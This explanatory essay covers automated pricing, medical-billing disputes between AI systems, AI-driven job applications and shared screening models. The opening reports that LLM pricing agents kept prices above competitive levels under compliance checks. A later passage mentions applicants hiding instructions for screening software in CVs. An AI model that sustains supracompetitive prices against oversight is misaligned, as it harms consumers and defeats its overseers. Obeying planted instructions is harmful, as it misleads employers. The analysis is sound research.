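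Automatic supervision also gives mixed results. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three versions of a compliance check on language-model pricing agents. One logged prices, one could ask the agent to revise a price once, and one could veto a price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision requests brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three versions.

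Assigning blame is also hard, because a court that looks for the firm that led prices up may overlook the firms that benefited. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini firm often led, but most of the extra profit went to rivals that had only followed.

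## What happens when both sides of a billing dispute are automated?

Sellers all gain when their pricing programs keep prices high, but a hospital and an insurer in a billing dispute want opposite things, since every dollar one wins comes from the other. Their programs can still settle into a costly pattern, because the money both sides spend on the dispute is lost no matter who wins. The clearest case is medical billing in the United States, where each insurer has its own rules and both sides have bought AI to deal with them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a workshop with hospitals, insurers, technology firms and federal agencies. It cites a 2019 estimate, made before hospitals had these tools, that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in American healthcare.

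### One claim, from the delivery room to the appeal

In an invented example, a woman gives birth in hospital and loses more blood than usual. An ambient scribe, a type of program, drafts the medical note from her conversation with the doctor. (Such scribes can also suggest diagnosis codes after a visit, according to ASPE, the policy office of the US health department.) A coding program then analyses the note and her laboratory results, detects a low haemoglobin value and proposes acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, as a second diagnosis.

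The second diagnosis is worth money because insurers base most payments for inpatient stays at American hospitals on the stay's diagnosis-related group, a category of similar cases (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*). Many groups have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a higher one. Suppose the higher tier pays $1,000 more for this stay.

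At the insurer, another program checks the claim, finds a diagnosis of anaemia but no blood transfusion, and pays for the lower tier. This is called downcoding. The hospital's software drafts an appeal that cites the laboratory value and the coding rules. The insurer's software requests more records, and the hospital's software sends them. The woman's care was the same either way, but if her plan makes her pay 20% of the bill, $200 of her own money depends on the result, and she may wait months to learn what she owes.

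A dispute can also begin before treatment. Under prior authorisation, the insurer must approve a service in advance, and a refusal or a request for more information starts another round. The Peterson report estimates that each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, so three rounds cost them $180 to $240 in total. Several workshop participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request. One provider complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

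### Why cheaper filings may save nothing

Economists use a simple model, called a contest, for disputes in which effort helps decide who wins. Suppose two sides fight over $1,000. Each decides how many filings to send (appeals, audit queries, requests for records), and its chance of winning is its share of all filings. If one side sends *x* filings at *c* dollars each and the other sends *y*, the first side's expected gain is

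1,000 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

Suppose two sides dispute $1,000, each filing costs $10, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the filings. If one side sends a single filing, the other's best reply is to send nine, which wins 90% of the time and leaves an expected $810 after costs. The best reply to nine is 21, and the best reply to 21 is 25. The escalation stops there because the best reply to 25 is also 25. Each side then spends $250 on an even chance of $1,000, an expected gain of $250. If each had sent a single filing, the odds would have been the same and each side's expected gain would have been $490.

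Suppose AI cuts the cost of a filing, *c*, from $10 to $1. One more filing is worth sending as long as the extra expected winnings, 1,000*y*/(*x* + *y*)², are more than *c*. When both sides send the same number *n*, this equals 250/*n*, so they stop at *n* = 250/*c*. Each side therefore sends 25 filings at $10 or 250 filings at $1. Each still spends $250, because it spends the whole saving on extra filings.

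The result is worse if the recipient also has to pay to process each filing, say $1. When filings cost $10 to send, each side receives 25 and pays another $25. When they cost $1 to send, each side receives 250 and pays another $250, which wipes out its expected gain. The processing cost gives the sender no reason to file less, because the other side pays it.

Both sides nevertheless have good reason to automate. If a filing costs the hospital $1 and the insurer $10, the hospital sends about 83 and the insurer about 8. The hospital wins 91% of the time and gains about $826, while the insurer gains about $8. Suppose the software itself costs $50 per dispute, and ignore the cost of reading. The expected gains are then as follows, with the hospital's first:

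| | Insurer by hand | Insurer automated |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital by hand** | 250, 250 | 8, 776 |
| **Hospital automated** | 776, 8 | 200, 200 |

Each side does better by automating, regardless of what the other does, so both automate and each ends up with $200 instead of $250. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the booking assistants faced.

A cap on filings lets both sides save money when filing gets cheaper. If a rule limits each side to five filings, both send five and the odds stay even. When the cost of a filing falls from $10 to $1, each side's spending falls from $50 to $5. The cap has to be lower than the number the sides would otherwise send, so a limit of 300 would change nothing in this example.

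The model assumes that both sides value the money equally, that every filing costs the same, and that the volume of filings alone decides the outcome. Real reviewers look at medical records. If a reviewer decides 80% of cases on their merits, regardless of how much is filed, the two sides are in effect competing for only $200, and each spends $50. Early filings also contain information the reviewer needs, so a very tight cap on filings would lead to wrong decisions. The model fits best when a dispute continues after the reviewer has the relevant facts, or when the side that stops replying loses by default.

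According to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, UnitedHealth projects that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million, partly by automating its revenue management. But a company that spends less on its own staff doesn't save the system money if it creates work for somebody else. The Peterson report found no evidence yet that speeding up steps in prior authorisation had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the AI was included.

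### What the insurers measured

The best evidence about this conflict concerns the first step, coding, and most of it comes from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of insurers that together cover about one in three Americans. For its March 2026 study, Wennberg and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data partner, analysed claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 from plans with about 62 million members.

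Hospitals coded a growing share of stays as complex. That share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

To estimate the cost of the change, the analysts compared actual spending in the later period with what it would have been if the mix of simple and complex stays had not changed. Suppose a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $15,000. If the complex share of 100 stays rises from 50% to 54%, the method attributes 4 × $5,000 = $20,000 to the change in mix. This excludes price rises, but it cannot distinguish sicker patients from more thorough coding. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that coding not matched by the care given caused about a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points.

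The study's evidence on care comes from maternity wards. In hospitals where the anaemia diagnosis from the invented claim had grown by 30% or more, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, and the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The study describes transfusions as flat. They actually rose by half, from a low base, but the diagnosis tripled. In other hospitals, the diagnosis went from 7.9% to 8.2% and transfusions stayed at 1.1%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen extremely fast, from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for it.

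The study estimates that this diagnosis added $22 million to maternity spending over the study period. The association's summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, says this increase occurred in one year.

The association's larger totals are much less certain. In its press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher…*, the association says only that about $663 million of inpatient costs and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient costs "may be tied to" aggressive AI-enabled coding. The trade publication Becker's, in *BCBS study*, describes both as national projections. Neither total appears in the study by Wennberg and colleagues, which doesn't cover outpatient claims.

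For the inpatient total, the association says it looked across the country for hospitals whose billing resembled that of known AI users. At one known user, complexity rose 6.7% after the hospital announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. The $663 million therefore seems to rest on similar billing patterns. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The outpatient figure is even weaker, because the association's summary links it only to "more aggressive coding practices", without mentioning AI.

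A second study, from September 2026, compared 2024 and 2025 with 2023 and estimated that more complex inpatient billing had added $942 million in costs over the two years, as Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Complex cases rose from 37% to 40% of inpatient cases, according to Wilkins (2026) in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, again without an increase in transfusions.

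The $942 million covers only Blue Cross companies' inpatient spending, so it should not be added to the March totals. Spread over the more than 100 million people these companies insure, it comes to less than $5 per person a year. It also measures the whole rise in complexity, not only AI's part. Luke Chalker, who co-wrote the analysis, said that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026).

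The association has a stake in these findings because its members pay the bills and negotiate rates with the same hospitals. It has also asked the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, for clear rules on AI coding tools, according to DistilINFO's *BCBS Urges CMS to Fix Medicare Advantage Fraud*. This is a reason to treat the association's interpretation more cautiously than its counts of diagnoses and transfusions.

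### Sicker patients or better records?

Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simple procedures out of hospital, which leaves hospitals with harder cases. It also cites the case-mix index, which is meant to measure how ill a hospital's patients are and rose by about 5% from 2019 to 2024. But the index is calculated from the payment groups that hospitals' own coding assigns patients to, so it would also rise if the patients were unchanged and the coding became more thorough.

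The maternity figures also count against this explanation, at least for anaemia. If many more women were bleeding dangerously, transfusions should have risen much more than they did, and it is hard to see why the change would not have occurred at most hospitals.

The other reply is that AI records real conditions that doctors used to leave out. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents hospital finance staff, says in the association's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation. Official coding rules support recording it in such cases. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, by a hospital documentation consultant, explains that a secondary diagnosis counts if it requires evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra monitoring. The consultant concedes that some hospitals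 over-report this anaemia and that some consulting firms have pushed the limits. The companies that sell the tools make a similar argument in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026), saying that the software corrects years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system.

The transfusion data don't rule this out. If the software finds mild cases that were always there, diagnoses will rise and transfusions won't, and every new diagnosis may be correct. The starting figures give this explanation some support, because the hospitals with fast-growing anaemia codes began at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere. But they then overtook the others, and catching up to 8.2% would explain about half of their rise to 12.3%. Part of this contrast comes from how the analysts chose the hospitals, since a group picked for steep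 growth will tend to start low and finish high. The audit points to real over-coding, but only at one outlier, and an insurer carried it out.

Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that even the association's vice president for clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, allows for "an element of correct coding", though Hashmi thinks technology-enabled upcoding is the more likely explanation. Both probably contribute, in proportions that probably differ from hospital to hospital.

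Vendors advertise that the tools raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples, including a promised return of five dollars for every dollar spent and a hospital system that credited one product with $11.3 million a year. The Peterson report describes a health system where revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month after it adopted an AI scribe. The report estimates that the scribes save only about two hours per physician a year.

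The Peterson report argues that the new codes raise spending even if they are accurate, and takes no position on whether they are. Insurers and hospitals agreed on their rates when hospitals recorded fewer complications, so insurers now pay more for the same care when hospitals record the same patients' complications in full. One insurer at the workshop accepted that the population was sicker and that AI was recording more of the illness, and concluded that prices would have to come down. Outdated rates seem a better way to frame the problem than false diagnoses, and they also explain how the harm can arise without fraud.

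### Denials, and the people who don't appeal

The American Hospital Association counters that some insurers use automated rules to cut payments for complex care without looking at the medical record, then reverse many of the cuts when hospitals appeal. It also says insurers have inflated diagnoses themselves. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the government pays insurers more for sicker members. A federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers.

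DHInsights cites a 2025 survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning in some way, and 77% did not disclose this to doctors and hospitals. Chalker told CNBC that at Blue Cross companies a qualified clinician always reviews a clinical denial. This doesn't address the hospitals' complaint about downcoding, in which the insurer accepts the treatment but pays less for it.

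Refusals are not always wrong. The Peterson report cites estimates that prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. But its figures also suggest that many refusals would not survive a challenge. Patients or their doctors appeal only 12% of Medicare Advantage denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed, so out of every 100 denials, about 10 are reversed and 88 stand uncontested. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 82% success rate can't be applied to all denials. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth used in connection with care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, a figure that calls for the same caution. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents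 about the algorithm.

Patients with private insurance appeal more often, but many still do not. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults in which 21% reported a denial in the family within the past year. Only about half of them appealed. About 43% of those affected said the denial had led to medical debt, and half of those debts were $1,000 or more.

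AI makes it much easier to write an appeal. Unell describes how a model can reuse the reasoning from cases where a state regulator overturned an insurer's refusal. Most patients also have a right to the insurer's file on their claim, which lets them find out what they are arguing against. ProPublica's *Claim File Helper* generates the letter that requests it. The success rates above are for appeals in general, so they don't show how often AI-written ones succeed.

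Automation could well improve matters here. Suppose an insurer denies 100 claims of $1,000 each. If patients appeal 12 of the denials and 82% of those appeals succeed, the insurer pays about $9,800 of the $100,000. If all 100 patients appealed and only 41% succeeded, it would pay $41,000, and careless denials would be far less profitable. The contest model leaves out this benefit because both sides in it are already fighting. When someone who would otherwise have given up files a first appeal, a reviewer gets a new case to consider. The twentieth exchange between two programs adds almost nothing, so a sensible cap would limit the number of rounds per dispute and leave everyone free to start one.

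### The rules so far

American rules on AI in coverage decisions mainly protect patients from being denied coverage without proper review. In Medicare Advantage, insurers must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, likewise requires a licensed professional, rather than software alone, to make such denials.

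A 2024 federal rule gives insurers in Medicare Advantage and several other public programmes 72 hours to answer an urgent request for prior authorisation and seven days to answer any other. By January 2027 they must also provide a standard electronic connection through which a provider's software can look up the requirements and receive the decision. More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. In traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation, the government is testing an AI-supported version for a few services prone to waste.

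None of these measures limits the number of rounds, and a deadline for each reply may simply make the rounds go faster. The human-review rules do not clearly cover downcoding, which is why legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills against automated downcoding in 2026. The rules also apply only to insurers. Hospitals' coding programs fall under general coding standards and the law against false claims, which can do little about a diagnosis that is accurate but trivial and brings in a lot of money. In the contest model, raising the cost of filing for one side lets the other win most of the time. Lawmakers may accept that because a wrongful refusal can harm a patient's health, but premiums will rise as a result.

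Participants at the Peterson workshop generally favoured changing the prices. Insurers could pay less for codes whose use has suddenly jumped and, in the longer run, recalculate what each payment group is worth now that software does much of the recording. In the contest model, each side spends a quarter of the sum in dispute, whatever a filing costs, which is a reason to expect more from changing prices than from better software. If the gap between two payment tiers shrinks from $1,000 to $400, each side's spending falls from $250 to $100.

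### Equilibrium, transition or old conflict?

The conflict is old. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study of hospital payments from 2012 to 2016 and a government review of Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019. Both found that human coders had drifted towards more severe and more expensive codes.

Mehmet Oz, the head of the Medicare agency, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first, then bring savings that make up for the increase, as Hughes (2026) reports in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*. This view has some support. The growth in complex codes should slow once most hospitals have the tools, because coding cannot become more complete forever, but spending would stay at the higher level. Some newer systems also try to settle a request during the patient's visit, before any dispute starts. In one pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the company Optum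 reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information.

Such systems work best on clerical disputes, where both sides would agree if they had the same documents. They help less when insurers disagree about what care is necessary, which is common. Four large American insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes are on all four lists.

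The incentives look like those of a harmful equilibrium. Suppose a simple stay pays $10,000, a complex one pays $15,000, and half of all stays are coded as complex, for an average of $12,500. Nearly all hospitals then buy coding software, which raises the complex share to 60% and the average to $13,000. The insurer responds by cutting all rates by 3.8%, which brings the average back to $12,500. The hospitals now receive the same average payment as before but also have to pay for the software. But a hospital that gives up the software and goes back to coding half its stays as complex receives only about $12,020 per stay. An insurer that stops its checks and rate cuts while hospitals keep coding intensively also loses money. Since whoever changes alone is worse off, the test used for the booking assistants implies that this is not a fault in anybody's system.

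The Peterson report warns that across-the-board cuts would also hit the hospitals without such software, which never shared in the gains and are disproportionately small, rural and independent. Patients and employers also lose, since their premiums pay for both sides' tools.

Both sides are still changing their behaviour, however. The complex share was still rising at the end of 2025, and several insurers have introduced downcoding policies, then paused or withdrawn them after protests. For now, this is best described as an old conflict that AI has made faster, with incentives that point towards a harmful equilibrium unless payment rules change. The billing data cannot show how much the two sides spend on the conflict itself, because they record only what insurers paid for care.

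## What happens to job seekers when applying and screening are both automated?

Unlike an insurer's claims program, which deals with one hospital at a time, a job seeker's program competes with every other applicant's for a few hours of a recruiter's attention, so most of the harm from an extra application falls on strangers. Employers respond with screening programs, and Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, calls the result an arms race. It can hurt applicants when the volume of applications buries good ones, and when many employers use filters that make the same mistakes, a problem known as monoculture.

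### A hundred seekers and a hundred jobs

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. Every seeker is well suited to ten of the jobs, and every job has ten well-suited seekers. An application takes half an hour to write, so people apply only to the ten jobs that suit them. Each employer receives ten applications, all from people who fit the job, and reads them all before choosing.

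Suppose 100 people are looking for 100 jobs, and software now writes and sends their applications for almost nothing. Every job is listed on two websites, and each person's software applies to every listing, so each person sends 200 applications and each employer receives 200 for its one job. An application's chance of success drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. The average person is no more likely to find work, because the number of jobs and job seekers hasn't changed.

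Suppose an employer has time to read ten applications and now receives 200, of which only 20 come from suitable people. If it reads ten at random, it will find one suitable application on average. So it buys a filter that passes 90% of the suitable applications and 10% of the unsuitable ones, which leaves 18 of each. If the employer reads ten of these 36 at random, it will find five suitable applications on average. That is much better than one, but only half as many as it found before the flood of applications.

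A seeker who went back to ten careful applications while others kept sending 200 would be worse off. Nine of the ten would pass the filter, but employers read only 10 of every 36 that pass, so a person would read about 2.5 of them. Seekers who keep sending 200 have ten read, five of them at suitable jobs. If all seekers cut back together, each would again have ten read, all at suitable jobs. An employer that gave up its filter while seekers kept sending 200 would also be worse off.

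The old pattern lasted only because applying was tedious. A seeker who sends 200 applications while everyone else sends ten gets about 168 of them read. At half an hour each, the extra 190 would take 95 hours, and few people would bother. (The example is unfair to automation in one respect. Real seekers often misjudge which jobs suit them, and applying widely can turn up a good job they would have ignored.)

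### What the counts show

*Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications in data from Ashby, a recruiting-software company. Employers received 121 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024 and 291 in early 2026. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the number doubled over five years (Ashby, *EMEA Recruiter Productivity*). In data from Employ, another software company, the average rose from 207 applications per job in 2024 to 258 in 2025 (HR Dive, 2026). Popular employers can get far more. The chief executive of the start-up Paces told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that the company had received 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight jobs.

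Not every employer is flooded with applications. BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* reports an average of only 31 applicants per open role among users of the iCIMS platform, and a 10% drop in applications in April 2026 while openings rose. Each of these counts comes from one company's platform, so none covers the whole job market.

Besides AI, a drop in hiring raises applications per hire, even if nobody applies more often. According to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, hiring was still 30% below its 2021 level after a partial recovery. If the number of applications stayed constant, that drop would raise applications per hire by 43%, while Perry's figure rose by 140%. The comparison is rough because the two companies have different customers, but weak hiring seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

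Applications have become less likely to lead to interviews. In Perry's data, 7–8% did in 2021, but by early 2026 the rate was 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical ones. Employers have coped better. The median time to a first hire has been steady since 2023, at about eight weeks for business roles and ten or eleven for technical ones, and the average recruiter makes more hires per quarter than in 2023. Employ's customers filled jobs slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024. However, in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026), an executive at the job site Indeed says that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic.

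It is hard to tell whether the filters produce better shortlists. Perry reports that interviewed candidates now receive offers at a higher rate than in 2021. But in the same data, employers interviewed about 18 people per technical hire, up from about 12, which is hard to reconcile with a higher offer rate. Employ's retention figures also conflict. More new hires left within three months in 2025 than in 2024, yet first-year turnover halved.

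The flood of applications makes it harder for employers to reply. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) describes a New Zealand survey in which 44% of the workforce said that an employer had "ghosted" them, meaning it stopped responding. A quarter had applied for a job that someone else already had. Advertising jobs is also cheap, and the hiring-software company Greenhouse told Walker that 18–22% of advertised jobs in a typical quarter are "ghost jobs", which employers are not actively trying to fill. If a fifth of advertisements are for ghost jobs, a seeker has to send an average of 12.5 applications to reach ten real vacancies, which adds to the flood. Indeed's chief executive sees a job market in which even qualified candidates cannot get hired, according to *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'* (Fore, 2026).

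### When a good letter stops meaning anything

The number of applications would matter less if employers could still quickly spot the strongest ones. Tailored letters used to help, mainly because they took effort to write.

Suppose a good programmer needs five minutes to understand a job post and write a letter that fits it, and a weak one needs half an hour. If both value their time at $24 an hour, the letter costs the first $2 and the second $12. If a tailored letter improves a worker's chances enough to be worth $8, only the good programmer writes one, and the employer can safely treat it as evidence of ability. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of costly signal in 1973. When AI reduces the cost to a few cents for everyone, both programmers send tailored letters. If half of the applicants are good, an applicant who sends such a letter has a 50% chance of being good, so the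 employer learns nothing from reading it. Applicants keep sending the letters because they cost almost nothing and an application without one might look careless.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with the internal records of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, split into those before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each application consists of a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer seemed to have read and understood the job post. Letters copied almost unchanged from a worker's earlier application got no credit for tailoring. The records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the post.

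| Freelancer.com coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |

"Clearly better" here means one standard deviation, a typical amount by which letters differ. Both letter figures for the later period come from its last four months. The price cut is large for jobs where the average bid was about $149, especially since workers had spent only about a minute and a half on the average application. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote higher-scoring letters, and workers with higher-scoring letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, scores no longer predicted ratings. Letters from the website's own AI tool, introduced in April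 2023, scored 11.9 on average, and the ones workers had spent more time on scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then removed cover letters from the model to see who would lose. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without letters, employers give more weight to price, and abler workers tend to charge more because the jobs cost them more to do. Wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. The model predicts a small overall loss and a large shift from able workers to less able ones. It probably overstates what has happened so far, because it assumes that letters carry no information, while on the real website they still had some influence.

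*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses the launch of the AI tool on the same website, where only members on certain paid plans could use it, to compare workers with and without access across 5.8 million bids. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, although this estimate is fragile. The link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit of writing a good one because other people had started using AI. This is the same kind of externality as in the booking game, but here the harm reaches these workers through employers' growing distrust.

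Employers shifted their attention to work history, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. Work history may also be a poor guide to ability, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they followed the market for only five months after the launch. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but workers were more likely to get an offer when they had spent longer revising it.

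Freelance coding is an extreme case because the jobs are small and employers rarely know the applicants. For an ordinary job, employers can use an interview or a reference instead of the cover letter. But interviews are also losing some of their value as evidence. Fortune (2025) reports a Greenhouse survey in which 65% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading from AI-written scripts, hiding instructions for the screening software in a CV, or appearing as a deepfake.

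Employers still hire strangers. In Perry's data, people who applied directly made up 52% of hires in early 2026, up from 38% five years earlier, while the share of referrals fell. But BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) reports that companies are giving a growing share of jobs to people who already work for them.

### A simulated market in which everyone has an agent

Most job seekers do not yet have an AI agent that applies for them all day. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas, Strange Loop Canon, 2026) simulates a market where everybody has one. Customers in this market hire contractors for jobs that range from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer weighs six attributes of a contractor, and the matching platform has to infer the weights. A match forms if it is good enough for both sides, and its value is the quality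 of the fit minus the cost of searching.

In the small version of this market, AI improved matches by working out what customers wanted from free text better than a standard form did. Krishnan and Imas then gave more and more customers an agent that could message contractors. When every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

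The total number of answers fell, as well as the response rate. Contractors answered 48 of every 100 requests in the original market. If they had still answered 48 when those 100 requests became 500, the response rate would have been about 10%. It was 2%, which means they answered only 10. The agents, each doing its job, together used up the capacity that all of them needed.

Introducing a price recovered most of the loss. Agents could then show how much their customers wanted a match by how much they were willing to pay, and no longer had to contact everyone.

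The simulation resembles hiring in that it has many senders, few inboxes and messages that take almost no effort to send. It shows that a collapse can happen even if no agent misbehaves and AI improves each match, but it cannot show how large the loss would be among real employers. The 88% figure depends on the settings that Krishnan and Imas chose, and their contractors lack the recruiters, filters and months to fill a post that employers have. The effects in real hiring have been much milder so far. Applications per hire rose about 2.4 times in Perry's data, and an application's chance of leading to an interview roughly halved.

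Pricing is also harder to use as a remedy in hiring. A customer who pays more for a plumber probably wants one more urgently, but an unemployed person who can't afford an application fee may want the job more than anyone. Very small fees might not help either. When Freelancer.com launched its AI tool, free members got six bids a month and a plan with 100 bids cost $8.95, or about nine cents each. Applications per job still more than doubled.

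### Why firms would choose the same screening model

Employers who receive hundreds of applications need a filter, and most will buy one rather than build it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens if they all buy the most accurate one. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then take turns in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

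A simplified example shows the trap. Suppose one candidate is worth 100 points more than any other, and the rest are all alike. A human evaluator has a 50% chance of spotting this person, independently of the other firm's evaluator. The algorithm has a 70% chance. If both firms spot the candidate, whichever goes first gets the hire. The average gains are as follows, with firm X's first:

| | Y uses a human | Y uses the algorithm |
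|---|---|---|
| **X uses a human** | 37.5, 37.5 | 32.5, 52.5 |
| **X uses the algorithm** | 52.5, 32.5 | 35, 35 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether the other firm keeps its human evaluator (52.5 rather than 37.5) or also uses the algorithm (35 rather than 32.5). So both adopt it, and each ends up with 35 instead of the 37.5 it would have had if both had kept their human evaluators. Two independent evaluators have a 75% chance that at least one of them will spot the best candidate. The shared algorithm has a 70% chance, and using it at a second firm doesn't raise that chance because both firms get the same result.

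Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, even when the algorithm works as intended. However accurate the human evaluators are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better without it. This happens only within a range of accuracy, which in the example is a chance of success between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better to keep its human evaluator. Above it, the firms hire better with the shared algorithm than with two independent humans.

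Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on this loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) In hiring, the price of anarchy is the best attainable value divided by the value in the worst equilibrium. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a human, which gives an 85% chance of hiring the best candidate. The chance in the worst equilibrium is 70%, so the price of anarchy is 85/70, or about 1.2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in models of this kind it never exceeds 2, for any number of firms and sources of advice.

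The proof considers the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. In an equilibrium, a firm that chose earlier has already hired some of these people. If they account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium also has at least half of that value, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each of those firms could do at least as well on average as hiring its own such person by switching to the ranking method it uses in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting more than half of the best total.

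Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse like the one in the contractor simulation. Still, losing up to half of the attainable value would be serious. The limit also holds only if every ranking method is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. It weakens if the methods are systematically biased against some candidates, and disappears if the bias is extreme. It also measures only the value of the people firms hire, not who gets left out.

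### Ten employers, one mistake

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and make identical errors, the chance is one in ten. Good candidates average one wrong rejection each in both cases, but with identical errors, 10% of them receive all the wrong rejections and the rest receive none.

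Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. If half of each employer's errors come from a shared model and half are its own, about one good candidate in twenty is still rejected by every employer. Employers that add their own checks to a shared filter may therefore protect applicants much less than they suppose, unless those checks can reverse the filter's rejections.

Applying to more employers can help a good candidate overcome bad luck if the employers make their mistakes independently, but not if they share a filter. Candidates rejected by a shared filter have no way of knowing that more applications won't help, so they keep sending them. The added applications then give employers another reason to rely on the filter.

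The same arithmetic applies to loans and housing. If most landlords in a city bought reports from one screening company, and its software confused a tenant with someone else, all of those landlords could reject the tenant. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for the danger that the same people are rejected everywhere. In lending, shared methods can also fail at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared the converging methods of credit assessment before the financial crisis to a crop with no resistance to a new pest.

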